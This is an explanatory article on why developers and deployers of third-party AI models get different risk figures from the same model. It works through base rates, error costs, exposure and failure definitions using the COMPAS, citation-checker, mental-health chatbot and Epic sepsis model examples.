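# Third-party AI models: why developers and deployers measure risk differently, and how pre-trained models are monitored

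## Developers, deployers and the risk figures that pass between them

A third-party AI model is a model that one organisation uses and another built. The developer trains a model, or builds a system around one, and supplies it to others. The deployer uses it for its own purposes. Hospitals run software that scores patients for the risk of a dangerous infection, lenders run credit scores, and many firms run language models, which take in and produce text. Often the deployer did not train any part of what it uses. In *Developing a Risk Identification Framework for Foundation Model Uses*, Piorkowski, Richards and colleagues (2025) of IBM Research assume that most organisations get their large general-purpose models from someone else. In a framework for bank examiners, the OCC (2026), which supervises national banks in the United States, lists credit decisions, payments, fraud detection and customer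 service among banks' normal uses of AI, and gives third-party and vendor risk its own heading.

A developer usually supplies figures with its model, such as an error rate or a score on a standard test. The deployer can sometimes use these figures to estimate its own risk, but they may measure something other than the harm it has to worry about. If the developer doesn't explain how it arrived at the figures, the deployer can't easily tell whether they apply to its own risk.

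### One model, three organisations

In a hypothetical case, a developer trains a language model on a large body of text, tests it and sells access to it. A software firm uses the model to build a product that summarizes a patient's record on one page for the doctor taking over the case. A hospital buys the product and starts using it.

The developer knows what text went into training and which tests it ran, including any it never published, but it may not know that the hospital exists. NIST's *Framing Risk* (2023), a chapter of the AI risk framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, notes more generally that organisations developing an AI system often lack information about how others may use it. If the product sends each record to the developer's servers and the contract permits it, the developer may see the records and the resulting summaries. It still does not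 see what the doctor does next, which determines whether harm occurs.

The software firm wrote the instructions that go to the model with each record, decided which parts of the record to send, and presumably tried the result on a sample. It knows only what the developer published about the model and what it can find out by experiment, which may not be much. According to Piorkowski and colleagues, organisations that acquire a model often get no details of how its maker built it or evaluated it for risk, so they rely on the supplier's documentation, white papers and public benchmarks (standard tests that anyone can run). Developers also usually keep the training data to themselves, so a buyer worried about bias or falsehoods in that data has to prompt the model many times and check its answers for signs of them.

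The hospital knows its patients. It also knows, or could find out, how rushed its doctors are, whether anyone checks the summary against the record, and what happens when the summary leaves out an allergy, but it may not know which model produced the summary.

So the knowledge needed to quantify the hospital's risk is split among three parties. According to NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023), which lists the framework's recommended outcomes, those in charge of one part of the process often lack full visibility of the other parts or control over them. Later decisions can then undermine good intentions at an earlier stage. In the hospital example, the developer might have tested summaries carefully, but the software firm might then have cut long records off at a fixed length to save money.

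An organisation can be both a developer and a deployer. The software firm is a deployer in its dealings with the model's maker and a developer in its dealings with the hospital, so any risk figure it gives the hospital may rest partly on one it received from the maker and could not check.

### What a risk figure has to specify

In everyday speech "risk" often means just the chance that something goes wrong. NIST defines it as a composite of two quantities, the probability of an event and the magnitude of its consequences. The simplest way to combine them is to multiply. List the possible harms, give each a probability *p* and a severity *s*, and add up the products:

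risk = *p*₁*s*₁ + *p*₂*s*₂ + …

Under the definition, risk must depend on both quantities, but it need not be their product. There are decent reasons to keep them separate. For example, multiplying them can give a thousand trivial slips the same risk as one fatal mistake, and a hospital may not want to treat those as equivalent.

A risk metric is a number meant to represent how likely or how severe a harm is, together with the rule for computing it. People tend to quote the number without the rule. Suppose the developer reports that its model makes an error in 1 percent of summaries, and the hospital produces 500 summaries a day. If that rate holds at the hospital, five summaries a day will be faulty. A doctor who reads 20 of them in a shift has about an 18 percent chance of seeing at least one faulty summary (1 − 0.99²⁰, assuming that errors are independent, which they may well not be).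 These three figures describe the same model behaviour in different units, but people would probably react to them quite differently.

Anyone with the volumes can convert the unit, but the definition of failure is harder to convert. Perhaps the developer counted every statement that the source document contradicts, including misspelt street names, while the hospital cares only about errors that could change a treatment. If one error in ten is of that kind, the hospital should expect one every two days. The developer's figure can also understate the hospital's risk, because a test that counts false statements may not count omissions, and then the 1 percent excludes the missing allergy.

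The error rate also depends on the population, which is the set of cases used to compute it. If the developer tested on news articles of a few pages and the hospital's records run to hundreds of pages, the hospital's rate might be 4 percent, or 20 faulty summaries a day. The hospital's rate can't be calculated from the developer's figure, so somebody has to measure it by running the model on hospital records or very similar documents.

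Even when the unit, failure and population are defined, the 1 percent gives only the likelihood of a failure, while its severity depends on how the model is used. Piorkowski and colleagues also illustrate this with summaries. A fairly low rate of false summaries may pose little risk when a person wants the gist of a film review, but a high risk when the document is a legal contract. They criticize the usual benchmarks for measuring how toxic or fair a model's output is without regard to any particular use, which makes the scores less meaningful when the model is applied to a specific task. A developer selling to thousands of customers could hardly do otherwise, since it has no single severity to report, but it can explain the rule behind its number so that customers can put in their own severity.

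### The passage in NIST's framework

In version 1.0 of its AI Risk Management Framework, published in January 2023, NIST lists third-party software, hardware and data among the obstacles to measuring risk. It says that third-party components can speed up research and development, but that risk can come both from the component itself and from how it is used. The developer's risk metrics or methods may not align with those of the organisation that deploys or operates the system, and the developer "may not be transparent about the risk metrics or methodologies it used". NIST adds that customers can complicate matters further by how they build third-party systems into their own products, particularly where they lack internal governance and technical safeguards.

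A developer's lack of openness does more damage than it may seem to, because it keeps the deployer from finding out whether their metrics are misaligned. If the developer in the example publishes its test documents and its definition of an error, the hospital can see that the 1 percent figure applies to news articles and, with some work, get a better one. If the developer publishes only the 1 percent, the hospital cannot tell whether the metrics match, so it would have no grounds for relying on the figure even if they matched perfectly.

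The paragraph is limited as evidence because NIST says only that these things *may* happen, without estimating how often or giving a worked example, and offers no procedure for reconciling two sets of metrics. It does fit with other difficulties on the same list. NIST notes that there is no consensus on robust and verifiable ways to measure AI risk, and that a measure can be oversimplified, open to gaming or blind to differences between groups of people. Risks measured in the laboratory may also differ from those that emerge in operation. A developer and a deployer acting in good faith could therefore still produce figures that do not match, because they have no agreed way to measure risk.

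Pre-trained models have already been trained on general data, and others use them as they are or adapt them to a narrower task. NIST observes that the developer of such a model can have a different perspective on risk from the organisation that deploys it in a specific case. Deployers may also fail to recognise that their own use carries risks that the original developer did not perceive. This problem goes beyond using different metrics for the same harm, because one of the organisations may not have identified the harm at all.

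Piorkowski and colleagues offer an explanation for why general-purpose models in particular open this gap. Developers used to build a model for one problem, such as whether to approve a loan or whether an image shows a cancer, and they gathered data for that problem, so checking the model was almost the same as checking its use. A general-purpose model has many uses, most of which its developer never considered, so someone has to assess the use separately from the model. Single-purpose models can also need this separate assessment. A lender who buys a credit score built on another country's borrowers knows what the score is for, but those borrowers may differ from the lender's own.

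Even if a developer and a deployer agreed on the risk figure, they could still disagree about whether to accept the risk. Risk tolerance is an organisation's readiness to bear risk in order to achieve its aims. NIST does not prescribe a level of tolerance because it depends heavily on context and use. It can also vary with an organisation's priorities and resources. When a developer describes a model's risk as acceptable, it is applying its own tolerance to its own estimate. A hospital that accepts this description is relying on the judgement of people who have different things at stake.

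NIST asks all parties to manage risk in the systems they develop, deploy or use, and says they share responsibility for making sure a system is fit for its purpose. That is sensible, but it doesn't assign particular tasks to anyone. The recommended outcomes are a little more specific. NIST wants an organisation to have policies for risks from third-party software and data, and a fallback for when a high-risk third-party system fails. The framework also covers the monitoring of pre-trained models. Another outcome bears directly on the problem of population, because it calls for someone to demonstrate the system's performance under conditions similar to those in which it will run, and in the hospital example only the hospital can say what those conditions are.

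### The revision of the framework

The framework, released on 26 January 2023, is not binding in itself. NIST's overview page, *AI Risk Management Framework*, describes it as intended for voluntary use. It is also being revised. According to a notice above NIST's *Executive Summary* (2023), the White House used its AI Action Plan of July 2025 to tell the agency to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. The notice doesn't mention third-party risk, so the instruction as described there gives no reason to cut the passages on metrics and pre-trained models, though it doesn't rule out cutting them either.

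On 9 December 2026, NIST (2026) released a draft of the successor, the SI Risk Management Framework 2.0, for public comment. "SI" stands for "super intelligence", which American federal documents have used since the autumn of 2026 to mean AI of every kind, whether or not it exceeds human abilities. Croxton (2026), in *'Super Intelligence'*, describes the usage as President Trump's attempt to rebrand AI with a term that already had a technical meaning. The draft's wording can still change, and the 2023 text remains the last finished version.

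NIST has not yet settled the division of labour between developers and deployers. *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), its bulletin of 2 November, reports on a May meeting where more than 400 people from government, industry and universities discussed what to do when AI systems fail or are attacked. The bulletin lists clarifying the responsibilities of model developers, deployers and users among the areas for future work.

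### Weights, interfaces and finished products

How much of a developer's figure a deployer can check for itself depends a good deal on how it gets at the model.

Some developers let others download the model's weights, the numbers set during training that determine how the model turns an input into an output. A deployer with the weights can run any test it likes, as often as its budget allows, on records it keeps in-house. If the developer has published its test and settings, the deployer can repeat the test and check whether it gets the same result. It can also keep the file and verify years later that it is unchanged. The deployer cannot learn from the weights what was in the training data, or which unflattering test results the developer left out. And the developer cannot repair the deployer's copy if a fault is discovered later.

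With the largest commercial models, the deployer more commonly pays to use an interface, sending text to the supplier's servers and getting text back. It can still test the model by sending it questions, within the supplier's terms and at the supplier's prices. But this tests the whole service, which may include filters and standing instructions that the deployer never sees, and the supplier can change any of it overnight. Many suppliers offer a pinned version, a named release that they promise not to change while they offer it. This helps a great deal, but the deployer has no file to compare, so it can only check that promise by watching whether the answers start to differ.

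The hospital in the example uses a model built into a product it bought. It has no access to the weights or to an interface for querying the model directly. It can only load a record and read the summary, so it cannot repeat the developer's tests. An update to the product might replace the model with another company's, and the hospital would find out if the software firm chose to mention it or the contract required the firm to.

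The hospital can still have clinicians check a few hundred of its own summaries against the records and count the errors that would have mattered. In one respect this measurement is better than any the developer could supply, because it uses the hospital's own patients and its own definition of failure. But if the count is high, the hospital will need the software firm's help to find out whether the fault lies in the model, the firm's instructions or a record that the product cut short.

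## How one model produces different risk figures for two organisations

Two organisations can run the same model, each measure it competently, and still get very different risk figures, mostly for arithmetic reasons. These reasons are easiest to see with a model that either raises an alarm or doesn't, such as one that monitors a hospital ward for infections. Such a model can make only two kinds of error, false alarms (false positives) and missed cases (false negatives). The same arithmetic applies to a model that writes text, once somebody has decided which texts count as failures.

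### Base rates

The developer of a model that alerts nurses to an infection usually reports the model's sensitivity, the share of infected patients who set off the alarm, and its specificity, the share of uninfected patients who don't. A nurse who gets an alarm wants to know how likely it is that the patient is infected. That probability is the positive predictive value (PPV), the share of alarms that are correct, and it depends on the base rate, the share of all patients who have the infection.

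Suppose the model has the same sensitivity, 90 percent, and the same specificity, 95 percent, in two hospitals. In the first, 20 percent of patients have the infection, so 2,000 out of every 10,000 are ill and the alarm detects 1,800 of them. It also goes off for 5 percent of the 8,000 others, which makes 400 false alarms. So 1,800 of 2,200 alarms are correct, or about 82 percent. In the second hospital, only 1 percent of patients have the infection. The alarm detects 90 of the 100 ill patients and goes off for 495 of the 9,900 others, so 90 of 585 alarms are correct, or about 15 percent.

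Writing *Se* for sensitivity, *Sp* for specificity and *p* for the base rate, correct alarms make up *Se* × *p* of all cases and false alarms make up (1 − *Sp*) × (1 − *p*), so

PPV = *Se* × *p* / [*Se* × *p* + (1 − *Sp*) × (1 − *p*)]

*The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (Pollanen, 2026) separates the model's contribution from the population's. The likelihood ratio is the sensitivity divided by the false positive rate (1 − *Sp*), here 0.90/0.05 = 18. Multiplying the odds that a patient was ill before the alarm by 18 gives the odds after it, so odds of 1 to 4 become 18 to 4, and odds of 1 to 99 become 18 to 99. A developer can supply the likelihood ratio, but the odds before the alarm have to come from the hospital. For an alarm to be right at least half the time, the likelihood ratio has to be at least (1 − *p*)/*p*, which is 4 in the hospital with many infections and 99 in the one with few.

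Pollanen examines the risk scores that American courts use to judge whether a defendant is likely to commit a violent crime if released before trial, using a commercial score called COMPAS as the worked example. In data from Broward County, Florida, 17.3 percent of defendants had a new arrest for violence, and the "high risk" flag for violence was right 47 percent of the time, with a likelihood ratio of about 4.3. In most American jurisdictions, the rate of re-arrest for a violent felony before trial is 2 to 5 percent. At 3 percent, the same flag would be right 12 percent of the time. This projection assumes that the likelihood ratio from Broward holds elsewhere.

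A buyer might not notice any of this from the usual validation study, because such studies tend to report the AUC, which measures how well a model ranks riskier cases above safer ones and does not change with the base rate. Pollanen estimates that a model with an AUC of 0.70 has a positive predictive value (PPV, the share of flagged cases that are truly positive) of around 70 percent when the base rate is 50 percent and around 10 percent when it is 3 percent.

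Benchmarks for language models can mislead in the same way, because their builders tend to include many failures. *HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) tested models as checkers of academic references, which matters to conferences because some authors submit papers with citations that an AI made up. About 54 percent of the references in the main test set were fabricated or wrong. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro caught 48 percent of the bad references and wrongly flagged 5 percent of the good ones, so roughly 92 percent of its flags were correct. Kim and colleagues put the realistic share of bad references at a conference nearer 2 percent, and at that rate only 16 percent of the model's flags would be correct. That was the best result among the checkers they had not helped to design.

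Even when an alarm is highly specific, many of its alerts can be false if cases are rare. In *Beyond Simulations*, Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026) studied Ash, a mental-health chatbot made by Slingshot AI, where most of them work. They used a language model to flag conversations involving suicide or self-harm. Clinicians who read a random sample of 600 conversations found six of that kind. The model had flagged all six and five others, so its specificity was 99.2 percent and its PPV, the share of flagged conversations that were real cases, was 54.5 percent. With only six real cases, the PPV and the perfect sensitivity are both very uncertain. In the wider audit, clinicians read the flagged conversations that the chatbot's separate safety classifier had not already detected. The researchers deliberately accepted false alarms because reading a conversation unnecessarily does much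 less harm than missing someone in danger.

### The costs of the two errors

A little algebra makes that judgement exact. Say a false alarm costs C_FP and a miss costs C_FN, in whatever unit the organisation likes, and that correct decisions cost nothing. If the probability of harm in a given case is *q*, then acting has an expected cost of (1 − *q*) × C_FP, because the action is wasted if no harm was coming. Doing nothing has an expected cost of *q* × C_FN. Acting is cheaper when

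*q* > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

If the two errors are equally costly, the threshold is 50 percent. If a miss costs ten times as much as a false alarm, the threshold is 1/11, or about 9 percent. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) gives the general rule, which is to choose the answer with the lowest expected cost.

Two organisations with different costs should therefore act on different scores from the same model, and they may not even agree on whether the model is worth having. Go back to the hospital where 1 percent of patients have the infection, with its 90 correct alarms and 495 false ones per 10,000 patients. If a miss costs ten times as much as a false alarm, the false alarms cancel out the benefit of 49.5 correct ones, and the hospital is ahead by the equivalent of about 40 caught infections. If the two errors cost the same, it is behind by 405 and would do better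 to switch the alarm off. The statistic behind this comparison is the net benefit:

net benefit = *Se* × *p* − (1 − *Sp*) × (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

where *t* is the cost threshold. It is positive whenever the PPV is above *t*. Here the PPV is 15 percent, which is above 9 and below 50.

Estimates of these costs can vary widely even within one field. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) cites estimates that failing to identify a future reoffender costs from 2.6 to more than 15 times as much as a false alarm. Those ratios imply thresholds from about 28 percent down to 6 percent or lower. It's also unclear whose costs should count, because the court sets the threshold but the defendant is the one who may be jailed.

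A developer who sells only a yes-or-no alarm has chosen the threshold for the buyer, and with it how bad a missed case is relative to a false alarm. Accuracy (the share of all answers that are correct) also weighs the two errors against each other. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (Flores, Schiff and colleagues, 2025) shows that ranking models by accuracy is the same as ranking them by expected loss when both errors count as equally bad. In cancer screening, that would count an unnecessary treatment as being as bad as a missed cancer.

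Selling the underlying score avoids this problem, but only if the score is calibrated, meaning that among cases with a score of 30 percent, about 30 percent turn out to be real. A change in the base rate breaks calibration. Suppose a score calibrated where 20 percent of patients are infected is used at the hospital where 1 percent are. If nothing else differs, a patient with a score of 50 percent now has about a 4 percent chance of being infected, and a hospital that wants to act at a 9 percent risk needs a cut-off of about 71 percent. Rescaling the scores fixes this. But Pollanen proves that a rescaling that keeps patients in the same order doesn't change the likelihood ratio at each cut-off, so it can't make a weak model better at distinguishing infected patients from uninfected ones.

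### Exposure

The number of failures an organisation should expect is the model's failure rate multiplied by how often the organisation uses it. If a chatbot fails badly in 1 of 10,000 conversations, a company that handles 50,000 conversations a day should expect five bad failures a day, while a clinic that handles 200 should expect one every 50 days. Both can correctly quote the developer's failure rate of 0.01 percent, but the company needs staff on hand for failures, and the clinic may well finish a month-long trial without seeing one. If failures are independent, the chance of at least one in *n* conversations is 1 − (1 − 0.0001)ⁿ, so a test with 1,000 conversations has about a 90 percent chance of finding none.

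The developer's exposure is the sum of its customers' exposures. A failure that each clinic encounters every couple of months might occur several times a day across all the developer's customers. The developer could therefore have better evidence about rare failures than any single deployer, provided that customers report them or it can see the conversations.

Anyone using a failure rate also needs to know which conversations it was calculated from. Stamatis and colleagues audited 20,000 Ash conversations and found three, all involving self-injury, in which the user had received no crisis resources. They report this as 0.38 percent, which is three out of the 800 conversations the language model had flagged. As a share of all 20,000, it is 0.015 percent. Both figures are fair, but someone who applied the 0.38 percent to every conversation on a service would predict 25 times too many failures.

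The smaller figure may be too low, because that audit could find failures only among flagged conversations. The random sample of 600 also covered unflagged conversations. It contained no failures, but with 95 percent confidence that rules out only a rate above about 0.5 percent. On a service with 50,000 conversations a day, 0.015 percent is seven or eight failures a day and 0.5 percent is 250.

### A different population

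All of these calculations treat sensitivity and specificity as fixed properties of the model, which is risky for models that learned from data. Medical statisticians often make the same assumption. *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research* recommends treating sensitivity and specificity as stable for practical purposes, though it notes that the population can affect them.

Kim and colleagues also tested their checkers on references to papers from 2024 and 2025, and GPT-5.1's false positive rate rose from 41 to 76 percent. The base rate can't explain this rise, because a false positive rate counts only genuine references. Models whose training data ended too early tended to treat unfamiliar papers as fake, and eight of the twelve wrongly flagged between 60 and 89 percent of the real papers. The rates for two Anthropic models with more recent training data hardly changed, though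 Kim and colleagues can't fully rule out that these models had memorised the papers. The deployer's instructions also affect the rate. In a smaller test with 150 references, changing only the wording of the prompt moved a model's false positive rate by 10 to 37 percentage points.

A model can perform differently on two populations even when their base rates match. Pollanen applies a hypothetical risk score, based on factors such as past arrests, to two groups with the same 3 percent rate of violent reoffending. Police watch one group more closely, so its harmless members have longer records. The score catches 62 percent of future offenders in both groups, but its false positive rate is 14.8 percent in the closely watched group and 1.1 percent in the other. Its positive predictive value is 11 percent in the first group and 64 percent in the second. These figures come from assumed inputs, so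 they illustrate the mechanism but don't show how large the effect is in any real court.

Sometimes the difference is something no test designer would have thought of. One Ash user had invented a private code of shapes and colours for self-harm and how close they were to it, and the safety classifier did not flag messages that used it.

No formula corrects for differences like these, so the deployer has to measure its own error rates. Hospitals did this with the sepsis predictor they bought from Epic, a maker of health-record software.

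### What counts as a failure

If an author cites a real paper but gets the conference wrong, is that a fabricated citation? Kim and colleagues found that conferences have not agreed, and that the answer decides which checker comes first. The top scorer on their main test was a two-stage system in which simple rules handle the clear cases and a language model handles the rest. If flagging a real work with wrong details counts as a false accusation, the rules alone do better. (Kim and colleagues built the rules themselves, alongside the test, so neither system's score is a fair guide to how it would do elsewhere.)

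The definition of the outcome can also change the base rate. Pollanen notes that 20 to 30 percent of defendants are arrested again before trial, while 2 to 5 percent are arrested for a violent felony, so a COMPAS flag looks far more reliable if any new arrest counts.

Risk figures also depend on which scores count as predictions. The American news organisation ProPublica reported in *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* that COMPAS's predictions of violent reoffending in Broward County were right only 20 percent of the time. Pollanen's figure for the same county is 47 percent. ProPublica's main analysis counted both "medium" and "high" scores as predictions of a new crime, while Pollanen looked at the "high risk" flag. This difference probably explains much of the gap.

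### The COMPAS dispute

Chouldechova's paper contains an identity that ties the base rate, the PPV and both error rates together. Let FNR be the false negative rate, the share of real cases that the model misses. Correct alarms then make up *p* × (1 − FNR) of all cases, and for each correct alarm there are (1 − PPV)/PPV false ones. Dividing the false alarms by the harmless cases, which make up 1 − *p* of the total, gives the false positive rate:

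FPR = (*p*/(1 − *p*)) × ((1 − PPV)/PPV) × (1 − FNR)

Suppose a model has a positive predictive value (PPV) of 60 percent and a false negative rate (FNR) of 30 percent in two groups. If the base rate is 50 percent in the first group and 30 percent in the second, the false positive rates are about 47 percent and 20 percent, so a harmless person in the first group is more than twice as likely to be flagged. If the error rates are equal instead, the PPVs differ. With a false positive rate of 20 percent and an FNR of 30 percent in both groups, the PPV is 78 percent in the first and 60 percent in the second. The same arithmetic applies to two hospitals with different base rates, so a vendor that promised both the same PPV and sensitivity would be committing to different false positive rates.

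In 2016 ProPublica reported that COMPAS was biased against black defendants. ProPublica analysed data on 7,214 people in Broward County and counted a medium or high score as a prediction of a new arrest within two years.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| New arrest within two years (base rate) | 51% | 39% |
| Medium or high score | 59% | 35% |
| Correct among medium or high scores (PPV) | 63% | 59% |
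| Medium or high score among those with no new arrest (FPR) | 45% | 23% |
| Low score among those with a new arrest (FNR) | 28% | 48% |

ProPublica relied on the two bottom rows. Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as their white counterparts to get a medium or high score, and white defendants who reoffended were much more likely than their Black counterparts to get a low one. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, relied on the PPV. Black and white defendants with a medium or high score were about equally likely to reoffend, and the company argued that an unbiased score produces unequal error rates when groups have different distributions of scores. It also dismissed the error rates as of "no practical use to a practitioner", presumably because a judge can't know in advance who will reoffend.

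ProPublica replied that the statistical point was true but incomplete, because the score also matters to people other than judges. It quoted the statistician Andrew Gelman, who said such a system might be unbiased from the sentencer's perspective but biased from the defendant's.

Northpointe also objected that including medium scores inflated the false positive rate. ProPublica's *Technical Response to Northpointe* cited the company's user guide, which says that supervision agencies are more interested in medium and high scores than in low ones, and added that the gap grew to three to one when only "high" scores were counted. Northpointe also accused ProPublica of neglecting the base rate. ProPublica answered that black defendants were 45 percent more likely to get a higher score even after it adjusted for later re-arrest, past crimes, age and sex.

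ProPublica's other answer on base rates was wrong. It concluded from likelihood ratios of 2.23 for white defendants and 1.61 for black defendants that a white defendant with a higher score was more likely to reoffend than a black defendant with one. Its own table shows the opposite (59 percent against 63), because PPV depends on the odds of reoffending in each group as well as on the likelihood ratio. ProPublica also wrote that 45 percent of black defendants with higher scores were misclassified. In fact, 45 percent of black defendants with no new arrest had higher scores, while 37 percent of black defendants with higher scores had no new arrest. A hospital manager reading a sales brochure will probably mix up these two metrics too, since people who had spent months on the numbers did.

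Chouldechova's identity shows that both sides' main figures can be correct, and that with base rates of 51 and 39 percent they more or less have to occur together. It doesn't determine which quantity should be equal across groups. Chouldechova suggests that it may sometimes be best to give up equal PPVs, for example by using a different cut-off for each group. Keeping PPVs equal while also matching the false positive rates would have meant missing around 70 percent of black reoffenders.

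The base rates are unreliable. They count arrests, and Chouldechova cites FBI figures that police clear only 46 percent of violent crimes and 19 percent of property crimes, so some of the people with "no new arrest" did reoffend. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) also found that a mistake in assembling the dataset had inflated the overall rate of reoffending from 36.2 percent to 45.1. Correcting the error hardly changes the false positive and false negative rates, but it lowers the overall PPV, from 61 percent to about 52 if the likelihood ratio for all defendants stays the same.

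Broward County, the deployer, chose not to use the separate version of the test that Northpointe offered for women. Among people with a "high" score, 47.5 percent of women reoffended, compared with 61.2 percent of men.

### Standard metrics or translated figures

NIST complains that nobody agrees on how to measure AI risk, and there is a good case for making developers and deployers use the same metrics. Kim and colleagues found that the makers of existing citation checkers had reported incompatible metrics on separate test data, so buyers could not compare the checkers. A conference can compare them if they are all scored on one test with one set of metrics. It doesn't need to know its own base rate to rank them by PPV, because a change in the base rate moves every checker's PPV in the same direction and doesn't change their order.

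But the checker with the highest PPV isn't always the best one to use, because the choice depends on how much harm a missed fabrication does compared with a wasted check. Suppose a conference receives 1,000 references, 20 of them bad. On Kim and colleagues' figures, Gemini 2.5 Pro would catch about 9 or 10 of the bad ones with 49 false alarms, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 would catch about 18 with 158 false alarms. Sonnet therefore raises about 12 more false alarms for each additional bad reference it catches. It is the better choice if a missed fabrication does more harm than 12 wasted checks, while Gemini is better if the harm is equal to between five and 12. If the harm is less than that of five wasted checks, the conference should use neither.

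It is also unclear which metric would become the standard. Flores and colleagues used a language model to review 2,610 papers from three machine-learning conferences held in 2024. Accuracy was the most common metric at two of them, and AUC at the third, which specialises in health. If developers standardised on what they already use, deployers would get accuracy, which weights all errors equally, and AUC, which doesn't show how often an alarm is right. NIST also warns that people can come to rely on a measure in unexpected ways.

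The alternative is to translate the developer's results into figures for each use, based on the deployer's own base rate, its volume and how bad each kind of error is for it. But a deployer may have to guess all three, and one that badly wants to keep a product can guess in its favour. Two deployers' translated figures are also hard to compare. The guesses needn't be very precise, though. Flores and colleagues propose averaging a model's performance over a plausible range of thresholds instead of fixing one. In the hospital with few infections, the alarm is worth having if a miss is more than 5.5 times as bad as a false alarm, so the hospital only has to decide whether it is.

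A metric with a common definition would remove the differences that come from counting different things as failures. Two hospitals using it would still get different answers if their base rates, exposure or the consequences of errors differed. A deployer can adjust for these differences by calculation, but a different population requires new measurements. It would therefore make more sense to standardise the information behind the final number than the number itself: how many cases the developer tested, where they came from, what it counted as a failure, and how many right and wrong answers of each kind the model gave. Kim and colleagues do something close to this by labelling every bad reference by type and publishing a re-scoring procedure, which a conference can use to apply its own definition of a fabricated citation to any checker.

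Northpointe and ProPublica could each calculate their preferred metric for the same defendants because the scores were available through a public records request and the outcomes through court records. A hospital that buys a model from a private company can count its own outcomes, but it can see only the test results that the developer publishes or the contract entitles it to see.

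## A sepsis predictor tested by the hospitals that bought it

Several hospitals that bought the Epic Sepsis Model measured their own outcomes and published the results, so anyone can compare the developer's figures with the deployers'. Sepsis is organ damage caused by the body's uncontrolled response to an infection. It contributes to about one in three hospital deaths in the United States, according to *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024). Prompt treatment saves lives. Epic's record software already held the data a warning system needs, which made the company's model easy to adopt. By 2021 hundreds of American hospitals were using it.

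### From patient record to alert

Epic built the first version on data from more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems from 2013 to 2015, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*. It is a logistic regression, a formula that adds up weighted facts about a patient and turns the total into a probability. *Accuracy of the Epic Sepsis Prediction Model in a Regional Health System* (Bennett, Russell and colleagues, 2019) lists the inputs as demographics, existing illnesses, vital signs, laboratory results, medication and procedures.

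The software gives each patient a score from 0 to 100 and recalculates it throughout the stay. At the University of Michigan's hospital, it does this every 15 or 20 minutes. When the score reaches a cut-off, staff get an alert in the record system. Each hospital picks its own cut-off. Epic suggested a cut-off between 5 and 8, and a committee at Michigan chose 6.

### The Michigan validation

In June 2021 Andrew Wong, Karandeep Singh and colleagues at the University of Michigan published a test of the model in *JAMA Internal Medicine*. They took its scores from 38,455 past hospitalisations of 27,697 adults, between December 2018 and October 2019, and checked which patients had developed sepsis. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the hospitalisations, or 7 percent.

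The AUC is the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen patient with the condition higher than a randomly chosen patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Epic had reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, but the researchers measured 0.63.

MedCity News' *Popular sepsis prediction model works ‘substantially worse’ than claimed, researchers find* (2021) misreported this number as the share of patients the model classified correctly, and Tech Brew (2021) made the same mistake. The counts in the study imply that at a cut-off of 6 the model classified about 80 percent of hospitalisations correctly, not 63 percent. A model that never raised an alarm would have classified about 93 percent correctly.

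The model raised an alert in 6,971 hospitalisations, or 18 percent of the total. Of those patients, 843 had sepsis, a positive predictive value of 12 percent. The model missed the other 1,709 patients with sepsis, for a sensitivity of 33 percent. The odds of sepsis were roughly twice as high among patients with an alert as among all patients.

Wong, Singh and colleagues also counted the sepsis patients whom the model flagged and doctors had missed. The model flagged only 183 patients who had sepsis and had not received antibiotics in time, or one for every 38 hospitalisations with an alert. Doctors still gave timely antibiotics to 60 percent of the sepsis patients the model missed.

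The burden on staff depends on how often they respond to the warnings. If they examined each flagged patient once, they would have had to examine about eight to find one who developed sepsis at some point in the stay. If they re-examined a patient every time the score exceeded 6, looking for sepsis in the next four hours, they would have needed 109 evaluations to find one case, according to Healthcare Innovation. Anand Habib, a San Francisco physician who wrote a commentary on the study, said on a podcast that a man with lung disease had set off warnings two or three times a day because he was breathless and his heart was racing.

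### Where the gap came from

Singh said that the two analyses used different definitions of sepsis and of when it starts, but he did not accuse Epic of miscalculating.

Epic had counted a patient as septic if the hospital billed for sepsis. The Michigan team used clinical criteria, including signs of inflammation and organ dysfunction within six hours of each other. Wong objected that a model trained on billing codes learns to predict who will be billed for sepsis, and billing practices differ between hospitals. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, later applied three standard definitions of sepsis to one set of the revised model's scores for the same patients. The AUC was 0.85, 0.89 or 0.94, depending only on the definition.

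The definition of sepsis also affects the base rate, and therefore the PPV. Bennett and colleagues tested the first version in five Colorado hospitals, using billing codes to identify sepsis. By that definition, 18 percent of hospitalisations counted as sepsis, and the PPV was 44 percent. By the odds calculation in the previous section, the same alarm would have had a PPV of about 20 percent at Michigan's base rate. The base rate therefore explains most of the gap between Colorado's PPV of 44 percent and Michigan's 12 percent. The choice of wards probably also raised Colorado's PPV, since four of the 15 were intensive care units.

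The timing of predictions can matter even more. Kamran and colleagues went back to Michigan's records, this time with 77,582 hospitalisations, and varied only which of the model's predictions they counted.

| Predictions counted | AUC | Sensitivity | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Before that point and before any sign of treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

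The signs of treatment were orders for antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test (a blood test that doctors use when they suspect sepsis). In 85 percent of sepsis cases, at least one of these orders came before the patient met the formal criteria. A doctor who has already ordered them doesn't need the alert, so the bottom row comes closest to measuring what the hospital was paying for. The model did slightly worse than chance in that row.

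It isn't clear how much of the original gap was due to timing. According to Singh, Epic set the onset of sepsis at the moment a clinician intervened. If Epic counted only predictions made before that moment, its test was strict about timing, and the higher AUC must have come from something else, perhaps the billing codes. If it also counted later predictions, timing could explain much of the gap. A buyer who had only the AUC range of 0.76 to 0.83 couldn't tell which predictions Epic had counted.

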